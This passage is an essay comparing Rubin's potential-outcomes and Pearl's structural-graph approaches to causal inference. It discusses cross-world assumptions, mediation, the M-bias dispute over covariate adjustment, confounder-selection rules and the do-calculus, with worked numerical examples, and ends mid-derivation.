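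Assuming independent errors therefore adds 123 − 19 = 104 constraints to ignorability, and the average causal effect requires none of them. Wang and colleagues remark that statisticians new to causal modelling often consider independent errors a mild assumption, because ordinary statistical models contain a similar-looking one. Many of these statisticians would call the absence of unmeasured confounding an extremely strong assumption.

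Only ten of the 104 constraints stay within a single world. One of them is that if everyone had less education, the people who would otherwise have had more would enrol at the same rate as the rest. An experimenter who could record the education people were heading for, and then change it, could check this. (There are fourteen single-world constraints altogether. Two make L independent of A(0) and of A(1), and twelve make each of the four outcomes independent of L and the matching enrolment choice. Ignorability already accounts for four of the fourteen.)

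The other 94 are cross-world assumptions. For example, whether someone would enrol with more education must be independent of whether they would find work with less. To check this, we would have to observe the same person with both levels of education. Randomising education would not help, because each person would still get only one level.

### What the extra constraints buy

The extra constraints can answer questions about how an effect comes about. Imagine that a lottery assigns the training places, that everyone complies, and that employers value a certificate M, which people can also earn without the course. The results are as follows:

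| | Share with certificate | Employment rate with certificate | Employment rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No course | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Overall, 54% of the trained and 26% of the untrained find work, so the course raises employment by 28 percentage points. How much of this increase would remain if the course did not change who holds a certificate?

We could give everyone a certificate, or give it to nobody, and compare Y(1,m) with Y(0,m). This is the controlled direct effect, and it can depend on m. The natural direct effect, the mean of Y(1,M(0)) − Y(0), instead leaves each person with the certificate status they would have had without the course. Discrimination law uses a similar comparison. In 1996 a US appeals court described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything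 else had been the same.

Pearl's mediation formula, published in 2001, computes the first term of the natural direct effect:

E(Y(1,M(0))) = Σ P(M(0)=m) E(Y(1,m) | M(0)=m)

= Σ P(M(0)=m) E(Y(1,m)), by cross-world independence

= Σ P(M=m | A=0) E(Y | A=1, M=m), by randomisation and no confounding of M and Y

The result is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18, and the other 0.10 comes through the certificate.

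The second line assumes that Y(1,m) is independent of M(0), which holds under independent errors but not under the single-world assumptions of a SWIG. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives bounds that don't require this independence. In the example, 80% of people would have no certificate without the course, and 40% would find work if they took the course and had no certificate. Between 20% and 40% of the population could be in both groups. Between 0% and 20% could be in both the 20% who would have a certificate without the course and the 60% who would find work if they had both course and certificate. So the mean of Y(1,M(0)) lies between 0.20 and 0.60, and the natural direct effect lies between −0.06 and 0.34, which means we can't tell whether the effect is positive without the cross-world assumption.

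Some people have argued that a realistic process could hardly satisfy the single-world assumptions while violating the cross-world ones. Robins and colleagues answer with a hypothetical pair of studies of river blindness. The first is a randomized trial of the drug ivermectin, whose participants can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect with immunosuppressants. In the second, people choose whether to buy ivermectin from local shops, and there is no clinic. A is trial membership, M is taking ivermectin, and Y is poor vision.

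People also differ in their willingness to accept medical treatment, which nobody has measured. In the trial, willingness affects who takes immunosuppressants, and so affects vision, but it does not affect who gets ivermectin. Outside the trial, it affects who takes ivermectin, but it affects vision only through ivermectin, so it is not a confounder in either setting. But it affects both M(0), whether a person would buy ivermectin outside the trial, and Y(1,m), the vision that person would have with a clinic available. This makes the two dependent, so the mediation formula generally gives the wrong answer. An experiment that randomised both A and M would show no confounding, and that result might reasonably make an analyst more confident in the formula despite this error.

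A defender of structural models can reply that the graph was wrong because it omitted willingness, which affects both ivermectin use and vision. A structural model that includes willingness does not justify the formula. Robins and colleagues accept that the errors could be independent in this larger graph, but they are concerned that someone with data only on A, M and Y could never discover the omission by experimenting on those variables. They add that "this is the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until we know which counterfactual model the speaker has in mind. The graph with only A, M and Y is correct under the single-world model but incorrect under the model with independent errors.

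Pearl also defends natural effects as useful for policy. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only through hypertension, that the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect hypertension, and that nicotine-free cigarettes will soon be on sale. Smokers who switched would have the same hypertension rate as people who quit, but would still take in the other toxins. Their heart attack rate would be the mean of Y(1,M(0)), which the mediation formula could predict from an existing trial of quitting.

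Robins and colleagues agree that the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes is worth knowing, but point out that Pearl's story describes an ordinary intervention on nicotine. They split smoking into nicotine N and the other components O, and ask for the mean of Y(n=0, o=1). This is a single-world quantity, and the same formula identifies it under single-world assumptions about N and O. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can test the prediction by assigning them to a random sample of smokers. This approach seems to keep most of what Pearl wanted from the example, but it only works when someone can name components of the treatment that could really be separated, and it is hard to see what these would be for race.

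### What each language expresses badly

A ministry deciding whether to close a voluntary programme needs to know the programme's effect on the people who enrolled (A=1). Do-notation cannot express this effect, because after do(A=0) nobody has A=1, so we cannot single out the enrollees. De Lara (2023) explains in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* that the do-operator distinguishes between distributions after different interventions, but cannot in general combine variables from before and after an intervention. Only the notation has this limitation, since a structural model defines Y(0), the outcome without the programme, for every enrollee, and Pearl writes such quantities with subscripts.

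Graphs cannot express monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment never moves anyone in the wrong direction. An arrow allows for an effect but does not give its sign. The same graph fitted both of the earlier rules for educated people, although the course harmed nobody under the first and 40% under the second. Assuming Y(0) ≤ Y(1) for everyone excludes the second rule and identifies the share of people helped as 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

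Economists also need monotonicity for Imbens and Angrist's formula, which estimates the local average treatment effect, the average effect on compliers (the people whom an offer persuades to enrol). Let c be the share of compliers and d the share of defiers, who would enrol only if they were not offered a place. Everyone else behaves the same way with or without an offer. If the offer affects employment only through enrolment, then

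effect of the offer on enrolment = c − d

effect of the offer on employment = c × (effect on compliers) − d × (effect on defiers)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the effect on compliers if there are no defiers. Defiers don't change the graph, but they can make the result badly wrong. If the course raises employment by 0.1 among compliers, who are 40% of the population, and by 0.3 among defiers, who are 20%, the ratio is (0.04 − 0.06)/0.2 = −0.10. The course would appear harmful even though it helps both groups.

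Monotonicity is a cross-world assumption, because it compares what one person would do with and without an offer. A lottery can show that offers raise enrolment on average, but not that they discourage nobody from enrolling. So users of potential outcomes also rely on cross-world assumptions, but they add them one at a time, whereas a structural model with independent errors brings in 94 at once.

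Potential-outcome notation is weakest when an argument needs many independence assumptions. In the mediation example, one assumption is that Y(1,m) is independent of M(1), and another is that Y(1,m) is independent of M(0). They differ by one digit, but an experiment on A and M could refute the first and could never test the second. Wang and colleagues say that practitioners sometimes assume such independences without a substantive justification. With a graph or equations, the analyst can ask whether anything affects both the certificate and employment, which is much easier to judge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend defining the effect with potential outcomes, stating the assumptions with a graph or structural model, and then translating them back into potential outcomes to find out which ones the result needs.

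### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The distrust of cross-world assumptions is connected to Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation". Robins and colleagues, for example, hold that a counterfactual is well defined only if a corresponding intervention exists, and they note that Pearl may disagree. Obesity is a standard test case for this requirement.

A follower of Holland would want to know whether an obese man would reach a body mass index (BMI) of 25 through exercise, surgery or a wasting illness before discussing what his risk of heart disease would then be. Pearl is willing to write do(BMI=25) without specifying how the man's BMI changes.

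Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, argues that the disagreement here is about whether a causal claim should refer to a particular manipulation or to a variable that several manipulations could change, not about whether people can manipulate obesity. The two approaches would agree if every way of losing weight had the same effect on heart disease. Otherwise, body mass index is an ambiguous treatment, like total cholesterol in the earlier example, and do(BMI=25) has no single effect either.

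The better approach seems to depend on the purpose. A health ministry has to choose between actual policies, such as a tax on sugary drinks or more surgery, so it needs to know the effect of each. A physiologist who wants to know whether body fat itself damages the heart would want to set aside how people lose it.

Race and gender are harder, because there may be no manipulation to specify. Pearl accepts do(gender) if there is a hypothetical manipulation, perhaps one available only to "Lady Nature herself". But neither formalism commits its users to a position. De Lara notes that the mathematics of potential outcomes does not require the treatment to be manipulable, and lists studies that have used potential outcomes for sex, race and biological factors.

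### Markus and Weinberger on equivalence

Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, accepts that Pearl can write structural models in Rubin's notation, and calls this a weak form of equivalence. Markus denies that the two theories are strongly equivalent, which would mean that they express "the same thing in different ways". One argument is that a structural model can rule out a correlation between two error terms when the corresponding potential-outcome model leaves open whether they are correlated.

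Weinberger objects that this compares only one model from each framework, when we should compare everything each framework can express. Another structural model, with a two-headed arrow for a possible hidden common cause, would cover the open case. But Weinberger concedes that such an arrow looks the same whether the analyst believes in the common cause or is unsure about it.

Markus also points out that Pearl evaluates counterfactuals within a model, so an analyst who adopts a false model has to accept false counterfactuals about a person. Potential outcomes do not require the analyst to adopt any particular causal model. Weinberger replies that the correct structural model would represent the person correctly. This seems right about what structural models can express, but it does not help an analyst who doesn't know which model is correct.

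The dimension count suggests that Markus and Weinberger are mostly answering different questions. Assuming ignorability gives a model with 123 dimensions, while assuming independent errors gives one with 19, so the two models differ in content. But a structural model that allows dependent errors has all 127 dimensions, so the structural framework can also express the weaker assumptions.

Weinberger attributes the dispute to the two sides' different aims, again using the example of people who are forced to join a job programme and gain less than volunteers. Pearl's approach requires the model to be right about these people too, but a researcher evaluating a voluntary programme may neither have nor want an opinion about the effects of compulsion. For this reason, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele treats consistency as an empirical assumption to be judged in each case, whereas in Pearl's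 framework it is a theorem. Pearl's approach requires stronger commitments than Rubin's but gives models that can serve many purposes, while conclusions reached with Rubin's approach may apply only to the study at hand.

### When the counterfactuals differ

De Lara describes a case in which the choice of framework changes the answer. Two analysts want to know whether a hiring process is fair. T is 1 for men and 0 for women, X is work experience, and Y is the score that an application receives:

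X = αT + e_X

Y = X + βT + e_Y

Here e_X stands for merit or effort, and e_Y is independent of T and X. With α = 2 and β = −2, men have two more points of experience than women for the same effort, and the recruiters deduct two points from men's scores.

The first analyst uses the structural model and changes T in both equations. Changing T from woman to man adds two points through experience and removes two through the deduction, so the effect is α + β = 0 and the process looks fair. The second analyst uses potential outcomes and assumes ignorability given experience, which amounts to comparing men and women with equal experience. The effect is then β = −2, and the process looks biased against men.

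Both calculations are correct, but the analysts mean different things by "if this person had been a man". The first analyst holds effort fixed and lets experience change, which gives the total effect of gender. The second holds experience fixed, which gives the direct effect. If the second analyst had meant the same thing as the first, ignorability would have been false, because women with the same experience as men have put in more effort, so as men they would have had more experience and higher scores.

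De Lara argues that no theorem requires analysts to derive potential outcomes from a structural model, as Pearl chooses to do. The translation theorems guarantee that some structural model matches the second analyst's potential outcomes, but that model may not describe how hiring works.

De Lara also proves that Y(0) and Y(1) each have the same distribution in both frameworks under certain conditions. It is enough that the outcome affects neither the treatment nor the covariates, that its error is independent of theirs, that ignorability and positivity hold, and that the treatment does not affect the covariates. This covers the usual clinical trial, where researchers measure the covariates before treatment. Even then, the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1) can differ between the frameworks. In one of De Lara's examples, the treatment raises everyone's outcome by exactly 1 in the structural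 model, but in the potential-outcome model the gains vary from person to person and average 1.

Many users of potential outcomes would reject the second analysis of hiring because they allow only covariates that the treatment cannot affect. De Lara answers that published work does apply ignorability to sex and race, and asks authors to say which definition of a counterfactual they use.

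## The dispute over which variables to adjust for

Analysts who adjust only for covariates that the treatment cannot affect still have to decide which of those to use. Between 2007 and 2009, *Statistics in Medicine* published two opposite answers. Rubin recommended adjusting for everything measured before treatment, and several users of causal graphs warned that this could create bias where there had been none. The translation theorems cover the mathematics of this question, so the two sides could not both be right about it.

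Rubin argued in a 2007 article that researchers should design observational studies like randomised trials. A trial balances every pretreatment covariate between the treated and the untreated, so an observational study should try to do the same. Rubin's main tool was the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates. In the training programme, the score is 0.8 for people with more education and 0.2 for the rest. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same score balances all the covariates that went into it.

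*Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) connects this advice with a question that the statistician William Cochran asked planners of observational studies in 1965: how would they run the study as a controlled experiment if they could? The paper also quotes a 2002 textbook by Paul Rosenbaum, who had introduced the propensity score with Rubin. Rosenbaum saw "little or no reason" in principle to leave out any variable that describes people before treatment.

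### Shrier's question

In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to the journal to ask whether propensity scores could leave more bias than a crude comparison, even in a very large sample. Shrier had in mind the following structure, in which A is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and U₁ and U₂ are hidden:

A ← U₁ → M ← U₂ → Y

In this graph, the treatment A has no effect on the outcome Y. M is a collider, so the path between A and Y is blocked until someone adjusts for M. But M looks like a confounder in a dataset, because it precedes A and is correlated with both A and Y. Among people with the same value of M, those with a high U₁ tend to have a low U₂, so adjusting for M creates an association between A and Y. The resulting error is called M-bias because the graph looks like the letter M when the hidden causes are drawn at the top.

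A linear example shows how large it is. Suppose that every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, U₁ and U₂ are independent, and every arrow has strength b:

A = bU₁ + noise

M = bU₁ + bU₂ + noise

Y = bU₂ + noise

The correlation between A and M is b × b = b², and so is the correlation between M and Y. The correlation between A and Y is 0, so the crude comparison is correct. If we regress Y on both A and M, the coefficient of A is

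[corr(A,Y) − corr(A,M) × corr(M,Y)] / [1 − corr(A,M)²] = −b⁴/(1 − b⁴)

For comparison, a hidden common cause of A and Y with two arrows of strength b would give an ordinary confounding bias of b².

| Strength b | False effect from adjusting for M | Confounding bias from a hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.008 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 | 0.49 |

At an arrow strength of b = 0.3, M-bias is about an eleventh of the confounding bias, but at 0.7 it is almost two thirds. The strength cannot go much above 0.7, because U₁ and U₂ would then explain more than 100% of the variance of M. The answer to Shrier's question is therefore yes, but the harm is small unless the arrows are strong.

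### The letters and Rubin's reply

As Sjölander (2009) noted in *Propensity scores and M‐structures*, Rubin's first reply clarified several points about propensity scores but did not discuss what Shrier asked. Sjölander answered that the scores do induce a bias in the M-structure.

Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, agreed, and explained the error in Rubin's own vocabulary. Treatment is ignorable before conditioning on the propensity score, but not at some levels of the score. Matching on the score balances the measured covariates, but it may unbalance hidden ones that were balanced before. The analogy with a trial fails because randomisation balances everything, including U₁ and U₂, whereas matching balances only M. Pearl added that in a very large sample, propensity scores give the same answer as ordinary stratification on the same covariates, so they cannot fix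 a bad choice of covariates.

Rubin answered the letters in 2009. According to Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, Rubin attributed them to an "unprincipled and confused theoretical perspective" and called leaving out some observed covariates "nonscientific ad hockery". One of Rubin's arguments was that a Bayesian conditions on all the data. Another was that M-bias is rare, because the crude comparison is unbiased only if the hidden causes are arranged precisely, which Rubin likened to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point".

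Pearl replied that no balancing is involved. In the calculation above, the crude comparison is correct for every value of b, because this depends only on which arrows are missing. That those arrows are missing is a strong assumption, however, and Pearl conceded that a pure M-structure may be rare in practice. He worried that smaller versions are common. Any covariate that causes neither treatment nor outcome, but is associated with both, may reflect several hidden factors, and adjusting for it will make those factors dependent.

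The example came from Rubin's 2007 article, which listed seat-belt use first among the covariates for a study of smoking in the US tobacco litigation. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease. Pearl suggested that it indicates a person's attitude to social norms, which may affect smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which may affect their susceptibility to lung disease. If these attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is the M of an M-structure.

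### Gelman's mediation

In July 2009, the statistician Andrew Gelman, a former student of Rubin, tried to mediate in a blog post titled *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (Gelman, 2009). He admitted that he found phrases such as "collider of an M-structure" completely opaque. He guessed that Pearl meant cases in which several biases cancel, so that removing one makes the total worse. An M-structure is different because it has no bias to cancel until someone adjusts for M.

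Pearl responded in the comments with the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but when the bell rings and the first coin is tails, the second must be heads. An analyst who adjusts for the bell could wrongly conclude that one coin affects the other. The statistician Larry Wasserman agreed with Pearl that the question had a mathematical answer, whether one used graphs or counterfactuals. Gelman was not persuaded that the example belonged to the same subject, and wrote in *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference* that the coins do not fit into Rubin's framework because in it decisions have causal effects and outcomes do not.

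Gelman also doubted the M-structure for a reason unrelated to notation. He argued that in social science every variable is related to every other to some extent, so he would rather estimate the strength of a link than decide whether it exists. The M-structure assumes that some variables have no arrow between them, so on this view it is almost never exactly right.

The discussion made progress when Gelman (2009), in *Rubinism*, distinguished two meanings of "conditioning". A Bayesian models the joint distribution of all the variables, including hidden ones, and then conditions on everything observed. This does not require using every variable as a regression predictor. If the model contains the M-structure, data on M do no harm. Likewise, Rubin had used instruments (variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment, like the lottery for training places) in work with Angrist and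 Imbens, but Gelman said Rubin would not put one into a propensity score.

Pearl accepted the distinction and concluded that if Rubin and Rosenbaum had always meant to keep such variables out of the propensity score, they had not said so in their published advice, and many of the practitioners who followed it were unaware of the problem. The Bayesian defence also does not seem to address Shrier's question, which was about propensity scores, where adjusting for M means matching on a score that includes it.

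In *Resolution of a Debate on Covariate Selection in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2009) proposed to settle the dispute by having analysts screen variables before putting them into a propensity score, because adjusting for most available measurements reduces bias but adjusting for some increases it. Under his proposal, a full Bayesian analysis need not exclude any variables in advance, provided that the model states the causal assumptions correctly. Pearl had heard no objection and declared the matter resolved, although it was still unclear how often variables that increase bias occur.

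### How much M-bias matters in practice

In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, Ding and Miratrix (2014) accepted that adjusting for M is wrong in an exact M-structure and asked what happens in linear models when the structure is slightly different.

First, they let the two hidden causes be correlated. The crude comparison is then biased too, because the correlation connects A with Y without passing through M. If this correlation and all the arrows have strength 0.2, the crude bias is 0.008 and the adjusted bias is 0.006. Next, they kept the hidden causes independent but let M affect both treatment and outcome, which makes it a confounder as well as a collider. With every strength at 0.2, the crude bias is 0.056 and the adjusted bias is −0.0017. When they gave all the arrows in this second model the same strength and varied it, adjusting gave the smaller bias over 75% of the possible range.

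Ding and Miratrix then argued that, in the seat-belt example, income and family background probably shape both of the attitudes that Pearl had treated as independent. Someone's attitude to health also probably affects whether they smoke, which would make that attitude an ordinary confounder. If we add an arrow for this effect and set the strength of every arrow to 0.3, the bias is 0.09 without adjustment and about 0.076 after adjusting for seat-belt use. Three other M-structures from the literature had similar problems. In one, from a study of education and diabetes, the collider was a mother's diabetes, which could also have affected her child's schooling. Ding and Miratrix concluded that in linear systems it is reasonable to adjust for all pretreatment covariates, except in some extreme cases.

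Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their analysis but not this conclusion. Pearl compared the M-bias that adjustment creates when the hidden causes are independent with the confounding that it is meant to remove when they are correlated. If all strengths equal b, Ding and Miratrix's formulas give a ratio of M-bias to confounding of b/(1 − b⁴), which is 0.2 to 0.3 for strengths of 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.69 to 0.92 for strengths of 0.6 to 0.7. (Pearl printed 0.94 to 1.37 for the stronger arrows, which matches a denominator of 1 − b².) Pearl therefore called the two biases comparable.

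Pearl also objected that Ding and Miratrix had concentrated on positive correlations, for which M-bias and confounding partly cancel. If the hidden causes are positively correlated but affect M in opposite directions, the two biases add up, and adjusting for M always increases the total bias. Pearl saw no reason to expect one case more often than the other.

Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, objected that Pearl's ratio compares a world with correlated hidden causes to a world without them, whereas an analyst has to choose whether to adjust within a single world. Even with the least favourable signs and all strengths at 0.2, adjusting increases the bias by less than a fifth. They had also found no published example with those signs. In the seat-belt case, both attitudes make people more likely to buckle up, and they are probably positively correlated. But Ding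 and Miratrix agreed that researchers should check for unfavourable signs and very strong relationships.

Ding and Miratrix seem to be right about the typical case, at least for linear models with moderate correlations. But this does not show that leaving out a covariate is unscientific. They defend adjustment by drawing a graph, judging which arrows are plausible, and calculating the bias with and without adjustment, which is close to what Pearl had asked for.

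### Variables that act like instruments

Adjusting for a second kind of pretreatment covariate can increase bias even though the covariate is not a collider. Suppose the training course does not help people find work, but unmeasured drive makes people more likely both to enrol and to find work. A lottery for places also affects enrolment. Comparing only people with the same lottery result makes the bias from drive worse.

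People enrol partly because of the lottery and partly because of drive. The lottery doesn't bias the comparison, since it has nothing to do with their job prospects. Among people with the same lottery result, the lottery can't explain who enrols, so drive explains a larger share of the differences in enrolment. As Ding and colleagues put it, the study is more like a randomised experiment if we don't adjust for the lottery.

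In the linear version, suppose drive affects both enrolment and employment with strength 0.3, and the lottery affects enrolment with strength z. Without adjustment, the bias is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adjusting for the lottery increases the bias to 0.09/(1 − z²), because it removes the lottery's share, z², from the variance of enrolment. With z = 0.7, the adjusted bias is 0.18, about twice the unadjusted bias. If drive did not exist, both biases would be zero, and adjusting would only make the estimate less precise.

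The economists James Heckman and Salvador Navarro-Lozano showed this effect numerically in 2004, and Jeffrey Wooldridge proved it for linear models in a 2006 technical report. Ding and colleagues extended it to a wide class of other models. In the simplest case, the instrument and the hidden confounder are both binary. If both make treatment more likely, their effects on its probability add without interacting, and the confounder also raises the outcome, then the adjusted estimate is at least as large as the crude one, which is at least as large as the true effect. This ordering can fail when the instrument and confounder interact. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the true effect is 0.0150, the crude estimate is 0.0173 and the adjusted estimate is 0.0172, so adjusting helps very slightly.

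### The modified disjunctive cause criterion

Researchers could settle all these cases with the backdoor criterion if they knew the whole graph, but they rarely do. In 2011, Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed the disjunctive cause criterion, which requires less knowledge. An analyst using it adjusts for every pretreatment covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. They proved that these covariates are enough to control confounding whenever some set of the observed covariates is. *Confounder Selection* (2022) calls this property remarkable and reports that VanderWeele revised the rule in 2019 to handle instruments and proxies for hidden confounders.

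Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, compare the main rules and recommend the revised one:

| Rule | Adjust for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretreatment | Everything that precedes treatment | Allows M-bias and includes instruments |
| Common cause | Causes of both treatment and outcome | Can miss a covariate that would block a path from a hidden common cause |
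| Disjunctive cause | Causes of treatment, outcome or both | Includes instruments |
| Modified disjunctive cause | The same, without known instruments but with proxies for hidden common causes | Requires the analyst to recognise instruments and proxies |

The common cause rule fails, for example, if drive affects enrolment only by leading people to attend an information evening. Attendance does not cause employment, so it is not a common cause, but adjusting for it blocks the path from drive to enrolment. The disjunctive rule includes attendance because it affects enrolment.

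The modified criterion combines advice from both sides of the 2009 dispute. It keeps Rubin's restriction to pretreatment covariates and much of his preference for including them, and it doesn't require a complete graph. It also adopts the graph users' principle that a covariate's causal role matters, and that an association with treatment and outcome is not a sufficient reason to adjust for it. Economists contributed a good deal to the exclusion of instruments.

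The seat-belt case remains unsettled, however. Seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor lung cancer, so the original criterion excludes it, as Pearl wanted. But if it is a proxy for a cautious attitude that affects both, the modified criterion includes it, as Ding and Miratrix would. The disagreement is now about whether seat-belt use reflects such an attitude, which researchers can at least investigate.

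Other variables are just as hard to classify. Attendance at the information evening would be an instrument if drive had no influence on it, but the analyst has not measured drive and so cannot check this. *Theory meets practice* (Schneeweiss, 2019) describes well-trained graduate students who feel "paralyzed" by real data because the variables are not labeled as common causes, instruments or colliders.

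### Theorems and defaults

Pearl blamed the dispute largely on Rubin's notation. A graph records that seat-belt use affects neither smoking nor lung disease by leaving out two arrows. In potential-outcomes notation, the analyst has to write two exclusion restrictions, and then independence statements about whatever causes seat-belt use. Pearl conjectured that people who find such knowledge hard to write down stop using it. He surveyed work on propensity scores and found that almost all researchers who did not use graphs thought adjusting for pretreatment variables was harmless, and that most were grateful for the correction. This is suggestive, but Pearl was a party to the dispute and gave no counts.

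The notation cannot have made the mistake unavoidable. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 example by Sander Greenland and Robins in which ignorability holds until the analyst conditions on a pretreatment covariate, and the economists used equations to work out the problem with adjusting for instruments. It is a theorem in both formalisms that adjusting for M creates bias in an M-structure, but no theorem in either establishes whether the next covariate in a dataset will resemble education or M.

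People filled that gap with the defaults of their own work. Rubin's came from randomised trials and Bayesian statistics, Gelman's from social data in which no relationship is exactly zero, and Pearl's from models in which a missing arrow represents knowledge that one variable does not directly affect another. A default can also shape a definition. Pearl quotes Rubin as saying in 2009 that strong ignorability "is defined to be conditional on all observed covariates". Under that definition, there is no name for a treatment that is ignorable given only some of them.

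We can't tell from the exchange how much of the disagreement came from notation and how much from habit, because the people who used different notations had also learned from different teachers and worked on different problems. To separate the two, someone would have to teach the same material to similar groups of students, each in a different notation, and compare the covariates they choose.

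## Why economics and computer science kept different notations

Nobody seems to have run that teaching experiment, but two disciplines have ended up with something like it unplanned. Economics students mostly learn causal inference through potential outcomes, and computer science students mostly learn it through graphs. Imbens and Pearl agree that graphs have not caught on widely, but they disagree about why. In a 2010 comment quoted by the blog The Incidental Economist, Imbens wrote that graphs had had "virtually no impact on practice in economics" after more than two decades. Pearl (2023), in *Causal Inference (CI)*, complained that "graph-avoiding frameworks" still dominated the field.

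### Pearl's inertia thesis

In his blog post *Are economists smarter than epidemiologists?* (2014), Pearl says he compared typical problems in economics and epidemiology by their number of variables, their data and their research questions, and found them "strikingly similar". Yet epidemiologists had adopted graphs and economists had not, and the only explanation he had left was culture. In an interview for *Observational Studies*, Pearl adds that graphs were unfamiliar to most statistical researchers, and that inertia is at least as strong in science as in politics. He dates the aversion to 1995, when Imbens and Rubin warned that graphs could "lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence".

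Pearl also argues that avoiding graphs makes some analysis harder, whichever notation the analyst prefers. Suppose an analyst has listed some independence assumptions and wants to know whether another one follows from them. Dan Geiger proved in 1990 that the work can grow exponentially with the length of the list. If a graph encodes the assumptions, the work grows only polynomially. Pearl also reports, without giving counts, that he has shown many audiences, including Imbens's group at Stanford, the same story in both notations, and that nobody could tell from the potential-outcomes version whether an assumption was missing or redundant.

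In the comments under the post, Imbens rejected the claim that he had vowed to avoid graphs, noting that he had once invited Pearl to present them to his graduate seminar at Harvard. He attributed the difference to researchers' preferences and the problems they work on, and said that persuasive real-world examples would do more to convince economists than attacks on their integrity. Another commenter, the economist Chris Auld, suggested that econometricians are simply more comfortable with equations than with diagrams, which is close to Pearl's thesis but doesn't criticize economists for it.

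Economists changed their notation around 1990, so inertia alone does not explain the history very well. For decades they had written structural equations, which are closer to Pearl's models than to Rubin's. According to Imbens, econometricians after Tinbergen and Haavelmo modelled only observed outcomes and dropped the notation for potential outcomes. That notation came back in 1990 with papers by James Heckman and Charles Manski. Pearl describes economists of the early 1990s as ecstatic to escape from linear equations. His nonparametric models with graphs reached statisticians in 1995, a few years after economists had returned to potential outcomes, so timing may have mattered as much as temperament.

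### Imbens's five reasons

Imbens's essay lists five features of potential outcomes that may explain their popularity in economics. Pearl (2020) answers each of them in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*.

| Imbens's reason | Pearl's reply |
|---|---|
| Potential outcomes easily express monotonicity and other restrictions on the shape of a response, such as concavity. | Structural models include potential outcomes, so they express monotonicity with the same formula. |
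| They match traditional economic models such as supply and demand, and the insistence on manipulable causes suits policy questions. | Economists' native vocabulary was equations among variables, and the insistence on manipulation obstructs sensible questions, such as how much damage an earthquake causes. |
| Popular research designs involve few variables, and economists have worked out once and for all when these designs identify an effect. | Most instruments are valid only given certain controls, and it is hard to tell good controls from bad ones without a graph. |
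| They can handle effects that differ from person to person, both in estimation and in the design of policies. | Nonparametric structural models have allowed for such differences since 1995. |
| They connect well with study design, estimation and statistical inference. | The early guidance helped researchers who had no other notation, but it also led to misconceptions about propensity scores. |

The replies about monotonicity and varying effects are correct, but they support using structural models rather than graphs. An economist who already has to write potential outcomes to state monotonicity may see little reason to draw a graph as well.

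Supply and demand illustrates Imbens's second reason. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − 2p loaves and bakers offer 10 + p. The market settles where the two are equal, at a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. If the government taxes each loaf by 6, bakers receive p − 6, so the new price solves 100 − 2p = 10 + (p − 6). Buyers pay 32 and the quantity falls to 36. To predict this, an economist needs to know what buyers and bakers would do at prices nobody has paid. The demand and supply functions are each a set of potential outcomes, one for every possible price. Tinbergen's notation in 1930 already had one symbol for any imaginable price and another for the actual one.

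Imbens tried to draw supply and demand as a graph and was not satisfied with the result. Arrows from price to quantity and back form a cycle, which a DAG does not allow. Making the two functions into nodes avoids the cycle, but then the nodes are not variables, and it is unclear whether the usual rules apply to them. Structural equations avoid this problem because one can solve the two equations together, as Haavelmo did. The example therefore counts against using acyclic graphs to describe markets, but not against Pearl's framework as a whole, which also includes structural equations.

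### What the do-calculus does

Computer scientists wanted something else from a causal language: a procedure that takes any graph and any question about an intervention and determines whether the data can answer it. Pearl's do-calculus supplies the rules for such a procedure. In a slightly simplified form they are:

1. *Dropping an observation.* P(Y | do(X), Z, W) = P(Y | do(X), Z) if X and Z block every path between W and Y once we delete the arrows into X.
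2. *Exchanging an action for an observation.* P(Y | do(X), Z) = P(Y | X, Z) if Z blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.
3. *Dropping an action.* P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y) if no chain of forward arrows leads from X to Y.

These rules can succeed where adjustment fails. Go back to the training course and suppose that unmeasured drive affects both enrolment and employment. No set of measured covariates blocks the path through drive. But suppose also that the course helps people only by giving them a certificate M, and that drive has no influence of its own on who gets one. Half of the population enrols, and the data look like this:

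| | Share with certificate | Employment rate with certificate | Employment rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Untrained | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The crude employment rates are 0.50 for the trained and 0.28 for the untrained, a difference of 0.22. The calculus splits the course's effect into two links.

The only backdoor path from course to certificate is A ← drive → Y ← M, and the collider Y blocks it. Rule 2 then gives P(M | do(A)) = P(M | A), so the course raises the share of people with a certificate by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

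From certificate to employment, the backdoor path is M ← A ← drive → Y, and adjusting for A blocks it. Rule 2 lets us use the observed employment rates at each value of A, and rule 3 lets us weight them by the ordinary shares of A, because the certificate does not affect enrolment:

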